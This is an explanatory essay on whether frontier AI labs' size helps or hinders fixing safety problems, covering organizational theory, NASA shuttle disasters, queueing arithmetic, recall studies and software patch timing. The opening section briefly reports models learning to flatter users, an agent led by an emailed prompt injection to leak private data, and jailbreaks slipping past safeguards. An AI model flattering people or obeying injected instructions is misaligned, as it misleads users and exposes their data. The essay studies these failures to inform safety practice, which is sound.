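# Does organizational size help or hinder fixing safety problems at frontier AI labs?

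## What counts as fixing a safety problem at an AI lab, and how is size measured?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. People use these models to write, look things up and program, and increasingly as agents, which act for the user through tools such as a browser or an email account. The models sometimes do harm. A chatbot may flatter someone into a bad decision, or explain how to make something dangerous when a user words the request in a way that gets past its safeguards. An agent may follow instructions from a stranger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how security testers got private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending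 an email with malicious instructions in it.

Once someone has found a fault of this kind, people keep running into it until the developer acts. The developer's size could affect how quickly that happens. Frontier developers range from organizations with a few hundred staff to divisions of companies with more than a hundred thousand. A big organization has to consult more people before it changes anything, which should slow it down, but it can also put more people and money into an emergency. No study has directly measured the effect of size on AI labs, so much of the evidence comes from other industries. Comparisons are also easy to get wrong, because "fixed" can mean a filter in one case and a retrained model in another, and a lab with many employees may have few users.

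There is no official list of frontier labs. A rough substitute is the set of developers that have published a policy for handling severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI models can do, lists twelve as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Nvidia, Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic. Not all of them train models close to the frontier, and the list includes no lab from mainland China, though a few arguably have strong enough models to qualify. The twelve vary widely in size, from Magic, a coding start-up, to Amazon.

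### Faults, mitigations and fixes

A safety issue is a model behaviour, or a gap in the safeguards around a model, that causes or could cause harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, distinguishes actual from potential harm in definitions that Ezell and colleagues adopt. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A single safety issue may have caused thousands of incidents, or none so far.

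How a lab has to address an issue depends on where the fault is. Ezell and colleagues distinguish four places. The fault may be in the training data, which includes people's feedback on a model's answers. Users tend to reward agreeable answers over correct ones, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter. The fault may also be in the learning method, the procedure that adjusts the model in response to the data. It may be in the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation, or in the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text and tool results into and out of the model.

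A mitigation is a quick measure that reduces harm before the developer has removed the cause. A fix, or patch, removes the fault itself or returns users to a version without it. Editing a system prompt can be either. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The fault was in the prompt, so removing the offending text would be a fix and would take minutes. If Grok had learned the behavior in training, adding a line to the prompt telling it to stop would only have been a mitigation. Raw comparisons of speed can therefore mislead, because a lab whose faults are in its prompts will look faster than a lab whose faults are in its training, whatever the size of either.

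### The available remedies

The quickest remedy is usually a change to the system prompt, because it needs no training. In September 2024, Anthropic used one to tell Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to describe news from after its training as unverified or as rumour. But prompt changes are weak fixes. The model may not follow the new instruction consistently, a jailbreak (an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block) may override it, and outside programmers who connect to the model directly may not receive the developer's system prompt.

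A filter takes more work. It is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens the main model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. Someone has to build it and decide how strict to make it, since a stricter filter catches more harmful text but also blocks more innocent users.

A rollback replaces the released model or program with its previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in spring 2025. It counts as a fix, and it can be fast because the older version has already been built and tested. But it works only if a recent update introduced the fault and the lab has kept the older version ready to run. It also removes any improvements the update made.

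Retraining can fix faults that the model has learned. It is the slowest remedy and, when it works, the most lasting one that keeps the product in service. Further training of a finished model takes much less time than building a new base model, which takes months, but even small changes to a model can have side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite work in which edits to a model noticeably lowered its scores on several standard tests. A lab that retrains therefore has more to check before release than a lab that edits a prompt.

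Finally, withdrawal means switching the model off. It may be the fastest step to carry out, but labs tend to leave it until last because customers lose the products they have built on the model. There is only a rough trade-off between speed and permanence. Prompt changes and filters are quick but let some problems through, and retraining is slow but durable, while rollback, when it is available, is both fast and a real fix.

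*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) also describes blunter measures available to a lab that serves the model from its own computers. The lab can block particular users, limit how often anyone may query the model, or forbid certain uses. In a hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour, and people then build agents that run a destabilization campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit only after several more months, once it has found the culprits and put better restrictions in place. Measuring only the time until the company restored the limit would count a quick mitigation as a fix and leave out the months of repair that followed.

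None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model on machines the developer does not control. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only the users who choose to download it, and the developer cannot recall the old one. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable."

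### The stages of a response, and the clocks

Fixing a fault involves seven stages. First, an employee, automatic monitor, user, outside researcher or journalist detects it. The finding then has to reach people who can act on it, which is easy when the finder sits beside them and much harder when it arrives in a support inbox. The third stage is triage, which means deciding whether the report is real, how serious it is and who must deal with it. Someone with authority then decides what to do. Engineers build the remedy, test that it works and breaks nothing else, and release it to every product that has the fault.

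If the stages run one after another, the total is simply their sum:

total time = detection + passing on + triage + decision + building + testing + release

The total is shorter when stages overlap, and if a failed test sends engineers back to build again, both rounds count. The time to fix is the part of this total from when the developer first has the finding to when the fix reaches users. It excludes detection but includes any days a report goes unread.

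A larger lab may be faster at some stages of fixing a problem and slower at others. Suppose a hypothetical small lab takes ten days to notice a fault, because few people use its model. It then takes half a day each to pass the finding on, triage it and decide what to do, two days to build the fix, one to test it and half a day to release it. A large lab notices the fault in three days, then spends two days passing the finding to the right team, one on triage, two on the decision, one on building (because it has more engineers), two on testing and one on release. The small lab's time to fix is five days and the large lab's is nine, but the fault lasts fifteen days at the small lab and twelve at the large one. Which lab is faster depends on when measurement starts, and a study that measures only from the first report will miss any advantage a large lab has in noticing faults.

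Some of the work of fixing a safety problem happens before the problem is found. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-part process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Preparation consists largely of settling what sort of finding triggers a response, who may decide, and what customers can use if the model is withdrawn, which makes the later decision faster. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared apply the same idea before launch by setting conditions for halting a planned deployment. Preparation also requires staff. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security operations centre, a team on duty typically around the clock, as a template. A week has 168 hours, so filling a single seat in such a team takes at least four people working forty hours each, and more once they take holidays. That would burden a lab of three hundred people far more than one of five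 thousand.

Disclosure time is measured separately from repair time, starting when the developer has the finding and ending when it tells the public, its customers or a regulator. A lab can fix a fault within hours and disclose it months later, or announce a problem the same day and take weeks to fix it. Delaying disclosure is sometimes deliberate and sensible. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the developer has had an agreed time to fix it, so that attackers do not learn of it first. Legal reporting deadlines, where they exist, apply to disclosure rather than repair.

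Ezell and colleagues point out that existing AI incident reporting draws largely on publicly available information, and that incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as a record of the model's reasoning. It is often just as hard to find out when a lab's staff first knew about a problem, and without that date nobody can calculate how long the fix took. A lab that publishes a detailed timeline may look worse than one that publishes nothing.

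### Four meanings of size

Size is usually measured by headcount, and recent figures are available for the two best-known independent labs. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report citing two unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its figures from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

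| Lab | Employees | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | March 2026 | Fortune |
| OpenAI (plan) | about 8,000 | end of 2026 | Fortune |
| Anthropic | roughly 940 | end of 2024 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | EconoTimes |

Anthropic's two rows show how quickly a headcount becomes outdated. Even if nobody had left, more than four in five of its employees in September 2026 would have joined within the previous 21 months. Any incident there in 2024 happened when the company had fewer than a thousand people, so classifying it by the company's present size would be a mistake.

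Size is harder to measure for labs inside larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which employs well over a hundred thousand people, and Meta's AI researchers work in a company of tens of thousands. Most of those employees sell advertising, run data centres or write unrelated software, and will never hear of a given model fault, so counting the whole parent company exaggerates the lab's size. But counting only the AI division leaves out the parent's lawyers, press office and product managers, who may well have a say in what happens to the model. The same problem applies to SpaceXAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Chinese lab DeepSeek is easier to count, with a staff in the low hundreds when it became famous in early 2025.

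The number of teams and approvals involved is probably closer than headcount to what people mean when they call a company slow, because it determines how much time and effort go into informing, consulting and getting agreement from other people. Headcount is only a proxy for it. A company of five thousand can act faster than one of three hundred if it lets the engineer on duty withdraw a model and the smaller company has to wait for its founder to approve everything. AI labs also have specialized review bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews and approves the descriptions of severe risks against which the company tests its models.

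Size can also be measured by users and products. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 9 million paying business users. That is about 2,000 for each employee in the March headcount, not counting people who use the free version. That many users will find faults sooner than any test team, but they will also send in far more reports, most of them about nothing serious. O'Brien and colleagues list data overload and false alarms among the difficulties of monitoring. Engineers also have to test and release the fix in each additional product.

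The remaining measures of size are money and computing power, and by these the independent labs are very large. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and the company had announced $110 billion of new investment in February. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and had $637 billion in computing commitments (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Its revenue per employee was $6.6 million, a little below the chip maker Nvidia's.

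Anthropic is small beside Alphabet by headcount but very large by almost any other measure. Nearly 2,000 customers each pay it at least $1 million a year, and half of the 500 largest American companies are clients. Close to half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate, so a corrected model may have to reach many customers through those companies' platforms. A lab like this might combine a small company's short lines of communication with a big company's resources, but it could equally have too few people to meet a big company's obligations.

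A wealthy lab can still lack slack, meaning spare staff, money or computing power that it could use in an emergency. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on personnel. If paying customers are using all of that computing power, Anthropic would have to take some away from them to retrain a faulty model quickly.

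## What does research on organizations predict about size and speed?

Researchers have debated for decades whether large organizations act more slowly than small ones, and they still disagree. Almost none of their work concerns repairing a faulty product, and the classic studies long predate AI labs, so the theories don't directly predict how a lab would behave.

### Inertia

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known account of slow organizational change in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Structural inertia is the tendency of established organizations to change more slowly than their surroundings, so a company that reorganizes every two years is still inert if its market changes every six months.

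Hannan and Freeman argue that customers, investors and courts prefer organizations that perform reliably and can explain afterwards how they acted. Organizations do this by working the same way from day to day, with written procedures, fixed duties and training that fits newcomers to their posts. Those without such arrangements tend to fail early, and the same arrangements make the survivors hard to change. Hannan and Freeman expected this resistance to change to grow with both age and size, since a founder can redirect twenty people by talking to them, while the head of a large organization has to work through delegated authority and formal rules. They expected small organizations to attempt change more often but to be less likely to survive it, so they did not think small organizations were better off overall.

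Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that large organizations will be slow to change their core, by which they meant an organization's stated mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. They expected everything else to change more easily. Most fixes at a lab don't affect its core, and repairing similar faults every week is the kind of repeated work they thought large organizations do well. Suppose a lab finds that its models flatter people because it trains them on users' ratings. It could add a line to the system prompt without changing its core. But to stop using the ratings, it would have to change how it makes its models, and perhaps how its managers judge success. The theory gives some reason to expect a large lab to be slow to make that change.

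In most industries, large firms are also old, but Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and most of its staff are newcomers. Such a company may have the coordination problems of a large firm before it has developed the routines of one, so it is hard to say what the theory predicts for it.

### Channels and hierarchy

The time and effort that workers spend consulting one another grows faster than the workforce. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained why in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If each of n workers has to coordinate separately with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 channels, because each worker has n − 1 colleagues and each channel joins two workers.

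Ten people have 45 channels and a hundred people have 4,950, so a tenfold increase in staff brings a 110-fold increase in channels. If each pair needed five minutes a week to stay in touch, each person in the group of ten would spend 45 minutes a week on it. Each person in the group of a hundred would spend eight and a quarter hours, which is more than a full working day.

Over a thousand people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and the managers decided that every programmer should have a copy of the project's documentation. Brooks recalled that within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and people had to file about 150 changed pages by hand every day. At the British computer firm ICL, Charles Portman, a manager, noticed that programming teams were taking about twice as long as they had estimated. He asked them to keep daily logs and found that programming and debugging filled only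 half of their working week. The rest went to things like meetings, broken machines and short unrelated jobs. Not all of that time was spent on coordination, and small firms also lose time to problems like broken machines.

Organizations usually use hierarchy to reduce the number of links between people. If the same hundred people are organized as one head, nine managers and ten staff under each manager, everyone except the head has one boss, so there are 99 links instead of 4,950. This works because most people do not need to know most of what their colleagues are doing. Someone who tunes a content filter can ignore the billing system, as long as somebody responsible for both systems notices when they affect each other.

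Hierarchy reduces direct contact between people in different branches. A staff member who notices something that matters to another team has to pass it through their own manager, the head, and the other team's manager before it reaches the person concerned. If each of those three people passes on the crucial detail four times out of five (an invented figure), it arrives about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and every added layer reduces the chance further. Brooks thought that a tree structure suited authority well but was only a "barely passable approximation" to how people need to communicate. Companies therefore add committees and task forces, which restore some of the missing channels but also some of the communication work that hierarchy had removed.

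The n in the formula is the number of people who must consult one another about a fix, not the company's total headcount. Brooks wanted to keep n low by using small teams in which one lead programmer makes the decisions and the others give support. If 200 people work in twenty such teams, only the leads need to coordinate, which cuts the channels from 19,900 to 190. Correcting a system prompt might involve five people at Google and five at a start-up, in which case the formula predicts no difference between them.

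Large organizations also can't easily use their extra staff to speed up a repair. Brooks describes three programmers with a four-month job who take two months to finish the first month's work. Their manager adds two newcomers, but one of the original three spends a month training them, the work has to be divided up again, and the product is as late as it would have been without help. Brooks's Law states that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A safety repair may last only days, which leaves even less time for training, so spare staff will help only if they already know the system. Larger teams are faster on very big jobs. Brooks estimates that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years and that even a brilliant team of ten would have needed a decade. Few safety fixes are nearly that large, though, and retraining a model mainly takes computing power rather than labor.

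### How warnings lose their force

A report can spread quickly through an organization without anyone acting on it. This happened at NASA before January 1986, when a seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed and the shuttle broke up, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had been finding damage to the boosters for years. Drawing on an archive of more than 200,000 documents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that NASA's managers had followed the rules. The official commission had blamed the managers because it thought they had broken rules and kept bad news to themselves.

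Vaughan's explanation was structural secrecy, which means that an organization's structure keeps people from knowing and understanding what happens in other parts of it, even when nobody is hiding anything. As an organization grows, people lose sight of what colleagues elsewhere are doing. Specialists use terms that others misread, summaries for executives leave things out, and rules that require wide distribution of documents produce piles of paper that nobody reads.

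NASA knew about the danger and had built a review process to guard against it. Before each launch, engineers circulated their risk assessments, and people from outside the team challenged them. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers received so much material that they came to depend on spoken briefings. They could challenge only what the engineers presented. The booster team judged the damage acceptable after one flight, then used that judgment as the baseline for the next, and reviewers confirmed it each time.

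On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference because the forecast was unusually cold and engineers at the contractor that made the boosters advised against flying. The call had no video. The contractor's staff went off the line to confer, and their managers overruled the engineers. Vaughan writes that when they came back and recommended a launch, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be called off. The booster team had the data but had never plotted temperature against booster damage for all the launches. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers did so, and the connection was plain.

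Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that pieces of foam broke off during launch. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about both problems, but they did not know how serious the problems were. NASA's internal safety office might have told them, but it depended on the rest of the agency for its money and authority, had lost staff to cuts and could not run its own tests. A frontier lab could fail in the same way if it recorded a safety problem and told the right people, but they did not understand how serious it was.

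The shuttle is weaker evidence about size than it first appears, because Vaughan had no smaller space agency for comparison and thought that the conditions behind structural secrecy were common to all organizations. The original misjudgment also took place inside one working group. A ten-person start-up can come to accept a fault in the same way, and it has no outside reviewers who might stop it. NASA's size weakened the review from outside the group. The agency was slow to fix ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving, but when a fault clearly threatened to bring a shuttle down, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, it halted flights until engineers had corrected it.

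### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow was even more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have some accidents however careful their staff are. Perrow called these accidents normal for that reason. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a small local fault became a near-disaster because operators misunderstood what the plant was doing and took the wrong action.

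These are properties of a technology, and a small company can run a dangerous one, but size matters indirectly. A lab that puts one model into a chatbot, a programming agent and an office suite has more places where a repair can have unexpected effects. Brooks estimated that a software repair has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new fault, because a fault with a local symptom often has causes or effects elsewhere and the person repairing it is seldom the person who wrote the code. If every repair, including a repair of a repair, has the same chance p of causing another fault, the average number of rounds of repair is 1/(1 − p), or 1.25 to 2 for Brooks's range. His figures are from the mainframe era and may not hold for language models. Still, if a larger lab's products are more entangled, its repairs should cause new faults more often and its testing should take longer.

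Perrow also doubted that an organization could combine central control with discretion on the spot, though a system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both. It needs central control because there is no time to discuss who does what, and discretion because only the people closest to the trouble can work out what is going on.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, at Berkeley, looked for organizations that seemed to avoid the spectacular failures that earlier studies expected most organizations like them to suffer sooner or later. They spent time aboard American aircraft carriers, where thousands of people launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. A carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, and they expected its crew to run it by the book, with formal orders and salutes. Their 1987 paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describes their surprise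 at how flexibly the crew worked. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck can suspend operations on seeing something dangerous, without asking a superior first.

La Porte and Paula Consolini extended the argument in a 1991 paper, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, the group studied three organizations: the carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three are large, and all were more reliable than existing theory predicted. When their work speeds up, authority moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and it moves back when things calm down.

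The psychologist Karl Weick turned such observations into general principles. According to a version published by Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, reliable organizations let decisions "migrate" to people with the expertise to make them and loosen the hierarchy at busy times. A later paper by Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, which Psych Safety also summarizes, describes experts from different departments forming a temporary network to deal with a problem and disbanding once it has passed. A frontier lab that worked this way would let the engineer on duty decide whether to roll back a model, and might then respond as quickly as a much smaller company.

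The carrier studies offer debatable support for that hope. Roberts, in *Organizing for Reliability*, later acknowledged that the original research looked at subunits, which did not necessarily represent the whole organization. A carrier also has to house and feed about six thousand people, and nobody claimed that its supply department was quick. So the studies show that a quick unit can exist inside a slow organization, not that large organizations are quick. The Berkeley group also chose organizations for their good records, which makes it hard to tell which of their habits caused the success. And the crews drilled constantly on equipment that changed little from month to month. The studies cover mitigations, such as stopping a landing, but offer little evidence about how long a fix, such as redesigning the aircraft, would take.

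### Slack, queues and approvals

High reliability depends on slack, which costs money, because the people who respond to an emergency have to be free when it starts. Brooks advised managers of large projects to keep two or three top programmers in reserve as a "technical cavalry" to send wherever problems arose. Three people are 1.5 percent of the staff on a project of two hundred, but half the staff on a project of six. This is probably the strongest argument that size should make a lab faster, and simple queueing arithmetic shows how large the benefit could be.

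Imagine, as an illustration, a lab with a single employee who handles safety reports in the order they come in. Reports arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random around an average, the service time. (Strictly, the calculation assumes exponential distributions for the service times and for the gaps between reports.) If the employee is busy 80% of the time, the average wait before work starts on a report is

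load / (1 − load) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 service times.

The figure is this high because reports come in clusters, and an employee with only a fifth of the day free takes a long time to clear a backlog.

Now give a larger lab ten such employees and ten times as many reports, and let the ten share one queue. Each is still busy 80% of the time. A new report has to wait only if all ten are busy, which happens about 41% of the time, and with ten people working, one of them soon comes free. The average wait falls to about 0.2 service times, a twentieth of what it was. The same calculation at other workloads gives these waits, in service times:

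| Share of time each responder is busy | One responder | Ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | less than 0.01 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 |

At any given workload, the larger team responds far faster. But a single responder who is busy half the time responds faster than ten who are busy 95% of the time, so a big lab that keeps its staff almost constantly busy can be slower than a small one that does not. The gain also depends on any of the ten being able to handle any problem. If the lab assigns one person to each of ten products, it has ten separate queues, and the average wait at 80% load goes back to four service times. Large companies tend to divide work this way, partly to reduce the need for coordination.

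Approvals can cancel the rest of the larger lab's gain. Suppose each report takes an average of one day of work. The small lab's lone responder then finishes a report in five days on average, including four days of waiting, and the larger lab's shared team finishes one in 1.2 days. Now suppose the larger lab requires three people to sign off on each fix, one after another. Each reviewer needs a quarter of a day per fix and is also busy 80% of the time, so each sign-off takes 1.25 days, including a full day of waiting. Three sign-offs bring the larger lab's total to 4.95 days, almost the same as the small lab's five, although they add only three-quarters of a day of work. A fourth sign-off makes the larger lab slower, at 6.2 days.

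The lab could recover much of this time without dropping any reviews. If its reviewers were busy only half the time, each sign-off would take half a day and the total would be 2.7 days. If they stayed as busy as before but the lab sent the fix to all of them at once, the slowest sign-off would take about 2.3 days, assuming their workloads are independent, and the total would be about 3.5 days.

In practice, a sensible lab moves dangerous reports to the front of the queue, so these averages overstate how long the worst cases wait. But the lab can do that only after somebody has read the report and recognized the danger, and reports also have to wait for that first reading.

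### Two sets of tests

Haveman (1993), in *Organizational Size and Change*, tested the two predictions against each other in an industry very different from AI. American savings and loan associations had mostly taken deposits and made home loans until deregulation allowed them to enter new lines of business. Large associations should have been slower to diversify if size mainly brings bureaucracy, and faster if it brings slack, decentralized structure and market power. Haveman modelled the rate at which associations of different sizes entered new markets, using seven outcomes.

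In three of the seven markets, larger associations entered at a higher rate. In the other four, the rate rose with size up to a point and then fell. Haveman concluded that both processes affected entry and that the advantages of size were stronger. This counts against the simple claim that larger organizations are slower. It also suggests a reason why people disagree, since comparing small firms with medium ones could give the opposite answer from comparing medium firms with giants in the same industry. But firms enter markets voluntarily, for profit, while a safety fix often costs money and draws attention to a mistake, so a firm's willingness to expand may be a poor predictor of its willingness to fix safety problems.

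Product recalls are closer to the subject. *Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) examined more than 500 toy recalls in the United States between 1993 and 2008. It measured the time from a toy's first day on sale to the recall announcement, which includes the time it took anyone to notice the hazard. This time varied with whether the company acted before or after people had reported harm, whether the defect lay in the design or the manufacturing, and whether a toy company, a distributor or a retailer issued the recall.

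A later study of toy recalls found that, when a hazard was severe, firms took longer to recall the product if they had been through recalls before or if the fault was in the design (MacEwan University, 2021). In the car industry, by contrast, experienced firms had recalled severely defective products quickly. The toy study's researchers, Etayankara Muralidharan and colleagues, suggest that firms fear an early recall will look like a sign of deeper problems in how they make things. Toy companies usually design in-house, so they can't blame a design defect on another company.

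A firm with many products has probably had more recalls, but that experience seems to have been associated with faster recalls in cars and slower ones in toys, which complicates the idea that large firms benefit from practice. Early detection may also help less than one would hope. *Before It's Too Late*, which combines a mathematical model of a profit-seeking manufacturer with data from the car industry, finds that a firm will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, and also when publicity about the recall would do more damage to sales. A large lab that finds a fault before anyone outside does might therefore have more reason to delay acting on it.

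Recall times are an imperfect guide to how fast AI labs fix safety problems. The official American definition of a recall, quoted in Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), covers actions by the government as well as by manufacturers, so some of the measured time may reflect how fast a regulator moved. A toy company also has to get objects back from people's homes, whereas a lab that serves a model from its own computers can change it for everybody at once. The fear of looking careless applies better to AI labs. None of these studies singles out size as a factor.

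### What each theory predicts at each stage

The theories disagree more about particular parts of a response than about the response as a whole. The table applies them to the seven stages from detection to release.

| Stage | What to expect if size slows a lab | What to expect if size speeds a lab up |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff see early signs and class them as normal (structural secrecy) | Specialist testers and a larger user base find faults sooner |
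| Passing on | Each layer adds delay, and the finding arrives without its seriousness (hierarchy, structural secrecy) | Reports go straight to people who can judge them (high reliability) |
| Triage | Separate teams for each product build up separate backlogs (queues) | A shared team keeps waits short, even when reports surge (slack) |
| Decision | Time grows with the number of sign-offs (coordination cost) | Staff on duty act first and inform managers later (high reliability) |
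| Building | Helpers from other teams need training, and changes to core methods meet resistance (Brooks's Law, structural inertia) | People who know the system start at once, with computing power to spare (slack) |
| Testing | Entangled products need more rounds of repair (normal accidents) | Dedicated teams test many products at the same time (slack) |
| Release | Products receive the fix on different dates (coordination cost) | A practised routine reaches every product together (structural inertia) |

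Structural inertia appears in both columns because Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that a large lab will handle familiar faults dependably but have trouble with faults that require a new way of working. A study that pooled the two kinds of fault might find no effect of size because the opposite effects could cancel out.

Some of the explanations would also leave different evidence. If structural secrecy caused a delay, internal records should show that someone knew of the problem long before the people in charge took it seriously, and ambiguous faults should last much longer than obvious ones. If too many approvals caused it, the records should show a finished fix waiting for signatures. If the organization lacks slack, delays should grow when several incidents happen at once and shrink in quiet weeks. A commercial motive would be harder to detect from outside, but a fix that had been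 ready for some time and was released only after a journalist called would strongly suggest one.

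## Do large software companies patch security flaws more slowly than small ones?

Security patching is the closest well-documented parallel to fixing safety problems at an AI lab. A security flaw is a weakness in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as read other people's files. Software companies fix these flaws in products that people are already using, and attackers may exploit a flaw before the fix is ready. For thousands of flaws, records show when the company learned of the problem and when it released a patch. Researchers call the company or project responsible for the program the vendor.

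*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the most direct test of whether vendor size affects patching speed. The researchers predicted that larger vendors would patch faster, as the argument from slack suggests. Their data came from SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that takes private reports of flaws, passes them to the affected vendors and publishes them later.

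Several vendors often have the same flaw because they share code or follow the same technical standard. Arora and colleagues therefore counted each combination of a vendor and a flaw separately, which gave them 1,429 pairs from 420 flaws and 310 vendors, or about 3.4 vendors per flaw. This overlap makes it possible to compare how quickly different vendors patched the same flaw. Comparing only their average patch times would reveal little about the vendors if large ones had harder flaws to fix.

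### Hazard ratios and unpatched flaws

Average patch times are misleading when some flaws are still open at the end of a study. Suppose two vendors each have ten flaws. Vendor A patches all ten, taking 40 days for each, while vendor B patches five in 20 days each and never patches the rest. If researchers average only the finished patches, vendor B looks twice as fast.

Arora and colleagues avoided this by modelling the hazard, which is the chance that a vendor patches a flaw on a given day if it hasn't already done so. Flaws still unpatched when the data ended count too, because each day without a patch is evidence of a low hazard. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that the first group patches its remaining flaws at twice the rate of the second.

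The study measured size by the natural logarithm of headcount, so each one-unit increase means about 2.7 times as many employees. When the model accounted for differences in vendors' usual patching speeds, the hazard ratio per unit was 1.04 and not statistically significant. Without that adjustment, it was 1.02 and significant at the 5 percent level. The study rejected its hypothesis that larger vendors patch faster.

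The ratios are easier to judge for a tenfold difference in staff, which is 2.3 steps because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3:

1.02^2.3 = 1.05 and 1.04^2.3 = 1.09

So vendors with ten times the staff had a patch rate about 5 to 9 percent higher. Publishing the flaw multiplied the rate by about 2.45. The table converts these ratios into days for a hypothetical vendor with a 2 percent chance of patching a given flaw each day. The row for 500 times the staff roughly matches the gap between a lab of 300 people and a company of 150,000.

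| Situation | Hazard ratio | Days until half the flaws have a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 34 |
| Ten times the staff | 1.05 to 1.09 | 31 to 33 |
| 500 times the staff | 1.13 to 1.28 | 27 to 30 |
| Flaw made public | 2.45 | 14 |

In this example, the estimated advantage of size is a week or less, even between the smallest and largest frontier developers, while publicity saves almost three weeks.

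The size estimate has several weaknesses. Arora and colleagues found headcounts for only 142 of the 310 vendors. The rest were probably mostly private firms and volunteer projects, so the smallest vendors may be largely missing. There is also less evidence about size than the 1,429 pairs suggest, because ten flaws at one company still describe only one company. This is a reason to trust the model with vendor effects more than the one without, even though its result is not significant. Finally, using a single ratio assumes that growing from 10 people to 100 has the same effect as growing from 10,000 to 100,000. If speed rose with size and then fell, as entry into new markets did for some of Haveman's savings associations, the two effects could partly cancel out in the estimate.

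A later blog post, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalyzed the team's data and found a clearer difference. It used a similar model, with a simple label for small vendors in place of headcount. Small vendors patched at a rate about 19 percent lower, a gap so large that chance alone would very rarely produce it. This can be consistent with the original finding. At 1.04 per step, a 19 percent gap would be expected if the larger vendors had about 230 times as many employees as the small ones, which is plausible for a group that ranges from tiny firms to Microsoft. The blogger thought the model fit the data poorly overall. Still, both analyses point the same way, and neither supports the idea that large vendors are slower.

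### How much of the disclosure effect is real?

Disclosure affects patching speed much more than company size does, but its effect is difficult to measure. In the data the blogger used, flaws that were public from the start stayed open longer than flaws reported privately. The blogger's explanation is that people who find very dangerous flaws tend to keep them private, and vendors deal with dangerous flaws first. A fair comparison therefore has to account for severity.

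The blogger tried to do so, but the published result is hard to use. According to the post's text, private reports took about 35 percent longer to patch on average, but the coefficients in the table are positive, which ordinarily means faster patching in this kind of model.

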